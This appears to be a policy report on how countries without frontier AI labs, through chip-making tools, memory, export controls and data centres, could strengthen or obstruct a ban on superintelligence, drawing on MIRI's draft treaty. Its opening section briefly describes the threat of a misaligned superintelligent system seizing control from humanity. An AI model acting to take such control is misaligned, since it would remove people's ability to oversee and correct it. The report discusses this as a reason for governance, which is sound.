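# What countries without frontier AI labs could do for or against a ban on superintelligence

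## What a ban on superintelligence would need, and who controls it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, and strong public support for it. A ban here means a binding rule against developing superintelligence, either permanently or until developers meet stated safety conditions.

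Calls for a ban on superintelligence come from two fears. One is that a system far more capable than people, with goals that nobody managed to set correctly, would take control from humanity and perhaps cause human extinction. The other is that a system that does obey could give the company or government that owns it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state.

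Countries other than the United States and China supply much of what goes into AI and hold most of the votes at the United Nations, so their governments could strengthen or weaken a ban on superintelligence. People usually discuss a ban as a matter between the United States and China because nearly all of the most capable AI comes from those two countries.

### Countries without a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a developer that trains the most capable general AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in the United States and a few companies do in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a broad category, and the two leaders are further ahead in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to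 train a model. Poleg's chart of training compute, which draws on the same database as the report, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the frontier total.

Every other country is a non-frontier state, whatever its wealth or size. The group includes Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Kenya and Peru. A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough economic, technical or diplomatic weight to influence Washington or Beijing, though usually only by acting with other countries.

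*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from a Californian law. France and Canada come close. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put those models below the threshold. The United Kingdom also fails the test because Google DeepMind, though it has many researchers in London, belongs to a Californian company.

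Both results are open to dispute, especially when applied to a ban. The threshold of 10^26 is a hundred times higher than the level at which the draft treaty below would forbid training altogether, so a French or Canadian company could be well behind the frontier and still have to stop its main line of work. A ban on research also depends more on where the researchers work than on where their company has its headquarters. Parliament could forbid that research in London even if Google or the American government objected, though Google could move the staff. The United Kingdom counts as a non-frontier state here, but unlike Germany and Japan, it has some power over one frontier lab.

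### The inputs of frontier AI

The chain begins with minerals such as copper, cobalt, gallium and tantalum, which are used in chips, servers and the power equipment behind them. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and Indonesia most of its nickel, while China refines much of what other countries mine. AI developers are small customers in most of these markets compared with the makers of batteries, cars and electrical grids.

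The most complex machines for turning silicon into chips use extreme ultraviolet light to draw features smaller than a virus. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. Their production is a chokepoint, meaning a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and nobody can replace quickly.

Chip factories are almost as concentrated. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the AI data research group Epoch AI, nearly all the world's AI chips pass through the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. TSMC then joins the memory and logic in a single package, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch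 AI found that in 2025 four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging. Other customers therefore get very little that could be diverted to AI in a shortage.

American companies dominate AI chip design, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. China has a small supply chain of its own, built around Huawei after American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. (Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may leave a country.) Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

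Data centres and their electricity come next. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving roughly 18 percent for everyone else. Counts of data centres are misleading here because they ignore size. The AI Index lists 529 in Germany and 523 in the United Kingdom, but only 449 in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government that hosts one of their sites controls the land, the permits and the grid connection, but the company controls the chips.

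The American position looks weakest on electricity supply. The world's AI data centres could draw about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition are straining the American lead, while Gulf states offer energy and capital to developers who want to build elsewhere.

Researchers are harder to assign to a country, because a state cannot hold them back as it can a machine. China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to figures from the data company Digital Science in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Outside China, the AI Index counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,000 in India, 49,000 in Germany and 34,000 in the United Kingdom. For a long time, researchers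 moved to the United States, and about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to the AI Index.

The last input is customers, whose payments have to justify the spending. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. So far, the revenue goes overwhelmingly to American sellers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A foreign government that closed its market would therefore hurt the American labs much more than the Chinese ones.

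### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty to show what a ban might look like. MIRI's staff believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the treaty's fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and admit that the political will for it does not exist. The text is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's estimate of the danger, because it lists what any serious ban would have to do.

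A ban first needs a definition of what it forbids. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but inspectors can't use that definition to decide which training runs to allow, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft's rules are therefore based on training compute. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Existing models may stay in use, but further training on them may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

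These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3×10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limits at a level they think is harmless with 2025 methods, with a safety margin in case methods improve.

The second job is to track the chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), move it into a declared facility and register it. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. With 16 H100s running at a realistic speed, a small owner could reach the permitted 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

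The third job, restricting research, is the most contentious. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which an unmonitored cluster could do in a week. A ban on large training runs would then fail even if everyone obeyed it. The draft therefore forbids or controls research into more efficient training of general AI, better AI chips, and training methods that spread the work over many small sites. It does not restrict work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but if algorithms keep improving at this rate, it is difficult to see how a long ban could work without restricting it.

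All of this depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. According to MIRI (2026), this requires knowing where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Large sites are easy to locate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and public permits, and already covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies can presumably do much better. Scher and colleagues think facilities with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips could be found, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Smuggling is a reason to be cautious about these estimates. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there.

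Checking how chips are used is harder. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could hinder it by requiring slow cables. The draft otherwise relies on resident inspectors, cameras and power readings until secure monitoring devices inside the chips are ready, which might take two to five years. It also assumes that running existing models does little to advance AI research, a judgement made about the models of August 2025. Later models are much more capable, so a ban adopted now would probably have to monitor what they are used for as well.

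### The place of other countries in the draft

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run this system. It would set policy by consensus, appoint the head of the technical body and approve short-notice inspections. Any amendment would need its agreement, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

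Other countries that joined would mostly take on duties. A party such as Brazil would ban large training runs, register its chips, admit inspectors, set up an agency to police research, and "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against countries outside the agreement. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. In return, Brazil could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, send a representative to the division that defines forbidden research, and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, request a short-notice inspection of another country. Countries that stayed out would get neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, it would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

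Taiwan is a special case because China would be unlikely to accept it as a party to a ban, yet no ban could work without TSMC. Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent. Taiwan is not a member, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States.

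The order in which states join matters as much as how votes are distributed. MIRI imagines that Washington and Beijing first agree with each other, then bring in the rest through persuasion, benefits and, if necessary, pressure. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow. That may well be right, but the first step depends on two governments that have not taken it, and the US government has rejected international control of AI. (A separate draft agreement starts instead from a coalition of middle powers.) MIRI's text does give other countries one opening, because the Council can grow and the likely candidates include states with "specific leverage over AI development". Leverage is the ability to change another state's choice by giving or withholding something it needs, and a country could use it to gain a seat on the Council.

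### Enforcing, legitimising and obstructing a ban

A non-frontier state can make three quite different contributions, and arguments about its importance often go wrong by running them together.

A country without a frontier lab can help enforce a ban. The Netherlands can refuse to ship chipmaking machines, South Korea can refuse to ship memory chips, and any country can search its own warehouses for undeclared chips. But enforcing a ban that the United States and China both want is much easier than forcing one on them, because a supplier that refuses to ship would have the support of both powers instead of facing opposition from at least one. Most of the hard questions about leverage concern forcing a ban on an unwilling power. Many governments would also start with few legal tools at home. Across twenty middle-power jurisdictions, only 22 percent of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues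 catalogued are binding law, and none outside the European Union requires the developer of a general model to have it evaluated.

Support from other countries can also give a ban legitimacy, meaning broad acceptance that the rule came about properly and that states ought to obey it. MIRI's draft has little of this because two countries write the rules, inspect everybody and judge violations. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, worry that unequal inspection could look unfair. The signatures of a hundred other governments would add legitimacy, but they would not stop a determined builder. The NPT has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it. Schwab and colleagues discuss a critique by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as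 a strategic necessity. They accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties for the frontier labs, but think these states can build the systems that support such treaties, such as testing bodies and channels for reporting incidents.

Finally, a state can obstruct a ban. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Obstruction also takes little hardware. If 16 H100s need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations, then 10,000 of them, properly connected, need a little over a day. Those 10,000 chips are less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, which the AI Index put at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A run of that size would not produce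 superintelligence with today's methods, but enforcement still needs nearly every supplier and host to cooperate, because one well-equipped holdout can do damage. A holdout is vulnerable, however, because it has to get its chips from somewhere.

### Five questions about leverage

A country's leverage depends on what it holds and whom it wants to influence. The answers to five questions show how strong that leverage is.

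1. Is the thing needed for frontier AI? Advanced memory is. A mineral may be essential to the electronics industry and still matter little to AI developers, who can outbid most other buyers for the small amount they use.

2. How much of it does the state control? ASML's monopoly on its machines is the extreme case. But a share of world output is not the same as control: the company may belong to foreigners, depend on foreign parts, or have plants abroad that would keep working.

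3. How fast can the target replace it? A rival source, a substitute material, a stockpile or a smuggling route all shorten the time. A data centre site in one country competes with sites in every other country that has spare electricity. Nobody else sells a working substitute for an extreme ultraviolet machine.

4. How soon would withholding it be felt? Cutting off finished chips bites first. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year, so a target that received nothing for a year would end it with less than a third of what it would otherwise have had. The chips it already owned would go on working, though, and Epoch AI finds that a leading design stays in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. Cutting off chip-making machines is slower, since existing factories keep producing, but the effect lasts much longer. Scher and colleagues treat the two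 differently for this reason, and their draft makes sales of equipment harder to approve than sales of chips, even between parties.

5. What can the target do in return? The United States and China can answer with tariffs, sanctions, export controls of their own or the withdrawal of military protection, and they can offer rewards to whichever supplier breaks ranks first. A state may hold something that is essential, scarce and slow to replace, and still not dare to withhold it.

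## Chip-making: the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Chip-making is the strongest case that countries without a frontier lab have on the first two of these questions, need and control. Few factories outside Taiwan and South Korea can make the processors and memory that developers want, and the Taiwanese and South Korean factories depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. It is harder to say how long a target could carry on without new supplies, and what the target would do to the supplier in the meantime.

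### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers build circuits by lithography, a process close to photographic printing. They coat a silicon disc, or wafer, with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. The lithography machine shrinks the pattern on a plate called a mask and projects it onto the film. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and other machines etch the material underneath or fill the gaps with metal. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers and must align each one with the last to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

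Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of these, called immersion machines, keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, which turns the tin into glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors instead of lenses.

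ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography because developing the machines took so long and needed so many partners. An EUV machine costs about $250 million, weighs around 180 tons and took nearly two decades to perfect before commercial use began in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led lithography, gave up on EUV during that time. A newcomer would also have to match ASML's suppliers. Germany shares in the Dutch monopoly because the mirrors come from Carl Zeiss, a German company. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* names these optics among the parts that Chinese engineers have struggled to copy.

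The leading AI chips need EUV because their speed depends on fitting tens of billions of tiny switches onto one piece of silicon. A factory without EUV can get closer to that density by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine, shifting the pattern slightly each time. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses this method to produce AI processors for Huawei. Each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips, so a country without EUV makes fewer and worse AI chips. A larger number of these chips can still reach a ban's limit if it is as low as 10^24 operations.

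### Factories, memory and materials

TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's contract chip-making revenue in 2025, and its share of AI chips is even higher. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too, but neither could quickly take over TSMC's AI orders, because engineers have to rework a chip's design for each manufacturer's process, which can easily take more than a year.

South Korean companies sell most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. In mid-2025 SK Hynix had roughly 60 percent of sales, and Samsung and the American company Micron had around 20 percent each. Micron makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

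Japan's role gets less attention. Tokyo Electron makes around 90 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. A handful of Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Lasertec dominates the market for machines that check EUV masks for defects.

Japan has already tried to use this kind of leverage against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring separate licences to export three chip-making chemicals there, including photoresist for EUV. Japanese officials kept approving many shipments, so the effect of a complete refusal remains untested. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running and immediately began looking for other suppliers. They found other sources for part of what they needed and, with government funding, helped Korean suppliers develop substitutes.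 Japan lifted the measures in 2023.

### Dutch export controls since 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how American officials tried to stop the sale. They first looked for a way to block it themselves, but their rules covered foreign products of this sort only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value, and a Commerce Department audit found that ASML's machine was below that threshold. They then held at least four rounds of talks, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo appealed to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and in July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had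 expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

The Dutch stopped the sale under heavy pressure, though they could legally have allowed it, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. Later accounts, such as Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), often credit American rules with stopping the sale, but the failed audit suggests that they didn't.

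Chinese factories kept buying immersion machines. The Dutch restricted these sales too, after an agreement with the United States and Japan (DutchNews.nl, 2026). From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence for all shipments of its NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment that summer. Around the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two of the newer models. This affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

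Only the United States restricted two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, until the Netherlands added them to its own list in September 2024, Bits&Chips reported. In spring 2024, American officials also urged the Dutch government to stop ASML from repairing machines already in China. The Dutch government did not go that far, but it confirmed in September that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled machines, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

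Much of the trade remained legal, and the current dispute is over this remaining trade. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill's stated aim is to keep "chokepoint" tools away from adversaries that cannot build them (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

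The Dutch government has been unusually blunt in opposing the US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He had gone to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, around the time the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on technology supply chains. If the bill passes, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider European countermeasures, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Congress may not decide on the bill until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

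So The Hague will stand up to Washington over ASML, at least in words. But it is doing so to sell more machines.

### China's replacements

Export controls have given Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy inferior machines at home. In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sterling reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion lithography machines. China plans to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 ASML shipped in 2025. A chipmaker with a free choice would avoid a less productive machine, but "for Chinese customers it may be this or nothing," Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling.

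China is further from making its own EUV machines. A team that included former ASML engineers built a prototype in a secure compound in Shenzhen, partly by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and some of them worked under false names. According to TechSpot, Beijing wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In June 2026, American officials said they had signs of EUV-related equipment reaching China from ASML, but they gave no evidence, and the company denies it.

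If those dates hold, the 2019 refusal will have kept EUV machines from China for nine to eleven years. Few export controls last that long, and such a delay would help any ban. The United States would start from a much better position than China if it tried to replace ASML, because part of every EUV machine already comes from California.

### How American rules reach Dutch machines

The United States can legally apply its export rules to a product made abroad in two ways. The first is available if American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value. In 2019 the EUV machine was below the 25 percent threshold used for this test. Under the second, the foreign direct product rule, the United States can require a licence for a product if a foreign factory used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it, even if the product contains no American parts.

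The United States has restricted chip sales from Taiwan and South Korea without either government having to pass a law. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule applied because TSMC's factories use many American tools. In December 2024 the United States used it again to keep South Korean high-bandwidth memory out of China.

The United States has tightened the component test too. In October 2023 it cut the threshold for American components to zero for certain immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, but exempted machines that the exporting country controls itself. This exemption let the Dutch government regain licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i in 2024 by agreeing to control them. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the American clause and calls the transfer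 "a technical change". The MATCH Act would go further and extend American jurisdiction to all allied chip-making tools built with American technology, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

ASML could not easily make its EUV machines without the United States. It makes their light sources in San Diego, at Cymer, which it bought in 2013, and American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV. Washington could probably stop the machines from reaching any customer with little Dutch help.

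If the Dutch government wanted a ban and the US government did not, US export rules could not force ASML to sell its machines, because they can only block sales. American officials could retaliate by blocking exports of the light sources made in California, but then TSMC and Intel would get no new EUV machines, which is what the Dutch would want. The US would more likely retaliate with tariffs, or by withholding other technology or military support.

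### Refusing American companies as well as Chinese ones

Dutch and Japanese export controls on advanced chip-making equipment are aimed at China. The suppliers lose some Chinese sales, but the United States asks for the controls and American labs benefit from them. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrain American labs too. Those labs get their chips from Nvidia and a few other designers, which depend on TSMC and SK Hynix, which in turn buy machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron. To slow down OpenAI or Anthropic, the Dutch government would have to refuse machines or repairs to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, or the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have to stop shipments to Nvidia.

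No government has publicly proposed either. MIRI's draft treaty would control equipment and chips everywhere, but only after the United States and China had agreed to it. The Netherlands signed an international call on AI in September 2026, but that is a much smaller step than refusing a licence to TSMC.

The Netherlands already has some of the legal powers it would need. EUV machines require export licences, and the government decides case by case on the newer immersion machines. To refuse a customer in a friendly country, it would still need grounds that could survive a court challenge, and European Union law limits the reasons a member state may give.

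The cost is a bigger obstacle. Losing all immersion sales and servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A refusal that also covered Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would take away most of the company's business, and the AI boom has made that business more profitable. ASML's third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion in 2026, and its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Dutch willingness to give up some Chinese orders is therefore poor evidence of how much the country would give up for a ban.

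### How long a cut-off would take to work

Suppose all sales of chip-making machines stopped in December 2026. At a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, the world's AI computing capacity would have risen from 17.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to roughly 56 million by then, so factories would have added about 39 million in a year. This scenario assumes that factories could keep up that pace with the machines they have, and it ignores old chips wearing out.

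Nobody has published a reliable figure for how fast a factory's output would fall if ASML stopped servicing its machines, so we also have to assume a rate. If output fell by 5 percent a month, world capacity, in millions of H100-equivalents, would change as follows.

| What stops | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 186 | 615 | 2,030 |
| Machine sales | 56 | 96 | 135 | 174 |
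| Machine sales and servicing | 56 | 85 | 100 | 109 |
| Shipments of AI chips | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

Stopping machine sales would end the rapid growth in computing power, but frontier training could continue at today's scale. Existing chips would last about four years, going by Epoch AI's figure for how long a leading design stays in use, and perhaps longer if nothing better came along. Factories would also keep making more. After three years, the world would have about a twelfth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. This estimate overstates the effect, because TSMC could switch production from phone chips to AI chips, and designers would keep getting more computation out of each wafer.

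Stopping servicing works faster because EUV machines need constant care. Tin fouls the mirrors, parts wear out, and ASML keeps its own engineers at customers' sites. At a loss of 5 percent a month, factories would lose half their output in a little over a year, and world capacity would level off at about twice today's. At 2 percent a month, halving the output would take nearly three years. Stockpiled spare parts and skilled local staff would slow the decline. China has about 343 machines of the older immersion type. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that if ASML stopped servicing its machines there, other technicians could take over and ASML would permanently lose its influence in the country. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. EUV machines would be harder to keep running than the older ones, although TSMC's engineers know theirs extremely well.

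A complete Japanese refusal to supply photoresist might stop EUV production lines sooner than a Dutch refusal to repair the machines, because photoresist usually spoils within a year and factories cannot build up a large reserve. However, customers would start looking for substitutes immediately, as the South Koreans did in 2019.

No version of the embargo would amount to a ban, because developers would keep the chips they already had and better algorithms would make those chips more useful. If algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 56 million H100s could do 27 times as much after three years as they can today. An embargo could slow the race, and it might persuade Washington or Beijing that a treaty was the better deal, but a ban would also require controls on what developers did with their existing chips.

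### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch government's dispute with China in the autumn of 2025 showed how quickly a larger power can retaliate. It concerned Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that was once part of Philips and makes basic chips for products such as car lights and airbags. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, gained the power to block decisions at the company by invoking the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. In October a court in Amsterdam, acting separately, suspended Zhang and placed nearly all the shares held by Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, under an administrator.

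The US government also played a part. It had put Wingtech under export restrictions in 2024 and extended them to subsidiaries such as Nexperia in September 2025. American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia could avoid the restrictions only if Zhang left, according to a court filing described in Newsday. Wingtech rejects the accusations against him.

China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong. The plant packages chips from Europe and had handled half of the company's global volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*. Each chip is cheap, but a modern car can need hundreds of them. Honda shut a factory in Mexico and cut its North American volume by 110,000 vehicles, its finance chief said, according to WardsAuto. Honda put the cost of the shortages at 150 billion yen, according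 to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025).

A trade truce between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping opened a way out of the dispute. *China lifts ban on Nexperia chip exports* (Shubhendu, 2025) reported that China ended the export restrictions in early November. On 19 November, Karremans suspended his order, calling China's measures a "show of goodwill". But in February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and the rest that had severely disrupted production.

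Nexperia and Wingtech are still fighting in court. A Chinese court froze about $315 million in assets of Nexperia and a related equipment business, and Nexperia has sued Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

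The minister's order lasted seven weeks, and the Dutch had no control over much of the settlement. This suggests that the Dutch government might not hold out over ASML, where the stakes are far higher. But China could retaliate so quickly because half of Nexperia's chips passed through a single Chinese plant, and ASML builds its machines outside China. Beijing would have to use other pressure, such as closing a market worth around €9 billion a year to ASML or withholding rare earths. Much of the damage from the Nexperia dispute also fell on carmakers in countries that had taken no part in it, so a coalition that withheld chips or machines would probably find friendly countries among the first to ask it to stop.

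### Military dependence in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have to worry about their security as well as lost trade. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help in a war, though no treaty guarantees it. A Taiwanese president who cut off chip supplies to American labs would risk losing that help. Many people in Taiwan also think TSMC helps protect them, because other countries have a reason to defend the source of their chips. A ban that reduced demand for the most advanced chips might weaken that reason.

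Taiwan's own export controls have mostly followed American priorities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that need a licence to buy its strategic goods. That September it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended them within days. Since Taiwan could not sustain a restriction against South Africa, it seems very unlikely to impose one on the United States.

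South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, hosts about 28,500 American troops, and relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. Seoul restricts the export of its core memory technology, mainly to stop competitors from acquiring it. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need American permission to bring in equipment, so Washington could punish both companies without weakening the alliance. Japan, which hosts even more American troops, would be under similar pressure.

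All of this would help a ban if the United States adopted one. Taiwan and South Korea would then find it very hard to refuse to cooperate, and inspectors could use the shipping records of TSMC and SK Hynix to count nearly every new AI chip, including those that smugglers later diverted.

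## Data centres and chip shipments in the Gulf and South-East Asia

AI chips need to be installed in data centres with cooling and a large supply of electricity. Some of these data centres are in countries that make neither the most advanced chips nor frontier models, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia. Their governments could close the data centres, report what goes in and out of them, or offer them to a lab that had moved abroad to escape a ban.

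### What a host government controls

The host government grants or regulates the land, building permits, grid connection and fibre-optic cables that a data centre needs. Its customs officers clear the servers at the border, and its police can enter the site. The government can keep a data centre from opening, or close a running one by cutting off the electricity and the fuel for the backup generators.

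The host country has much less control over what a data centre is used for. Only a few companies sell the chips, and American export licences can exclude certain customers or uses. Engineers can run the servers from another continent, and a model is a very large file that its owner can copy elsewhere or delete. An official inspecting the building could not tell by looking whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The official would need the operator's records, or continuous measurements of power and network traffic.

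### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the developer and the host government are hard to separate. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners.

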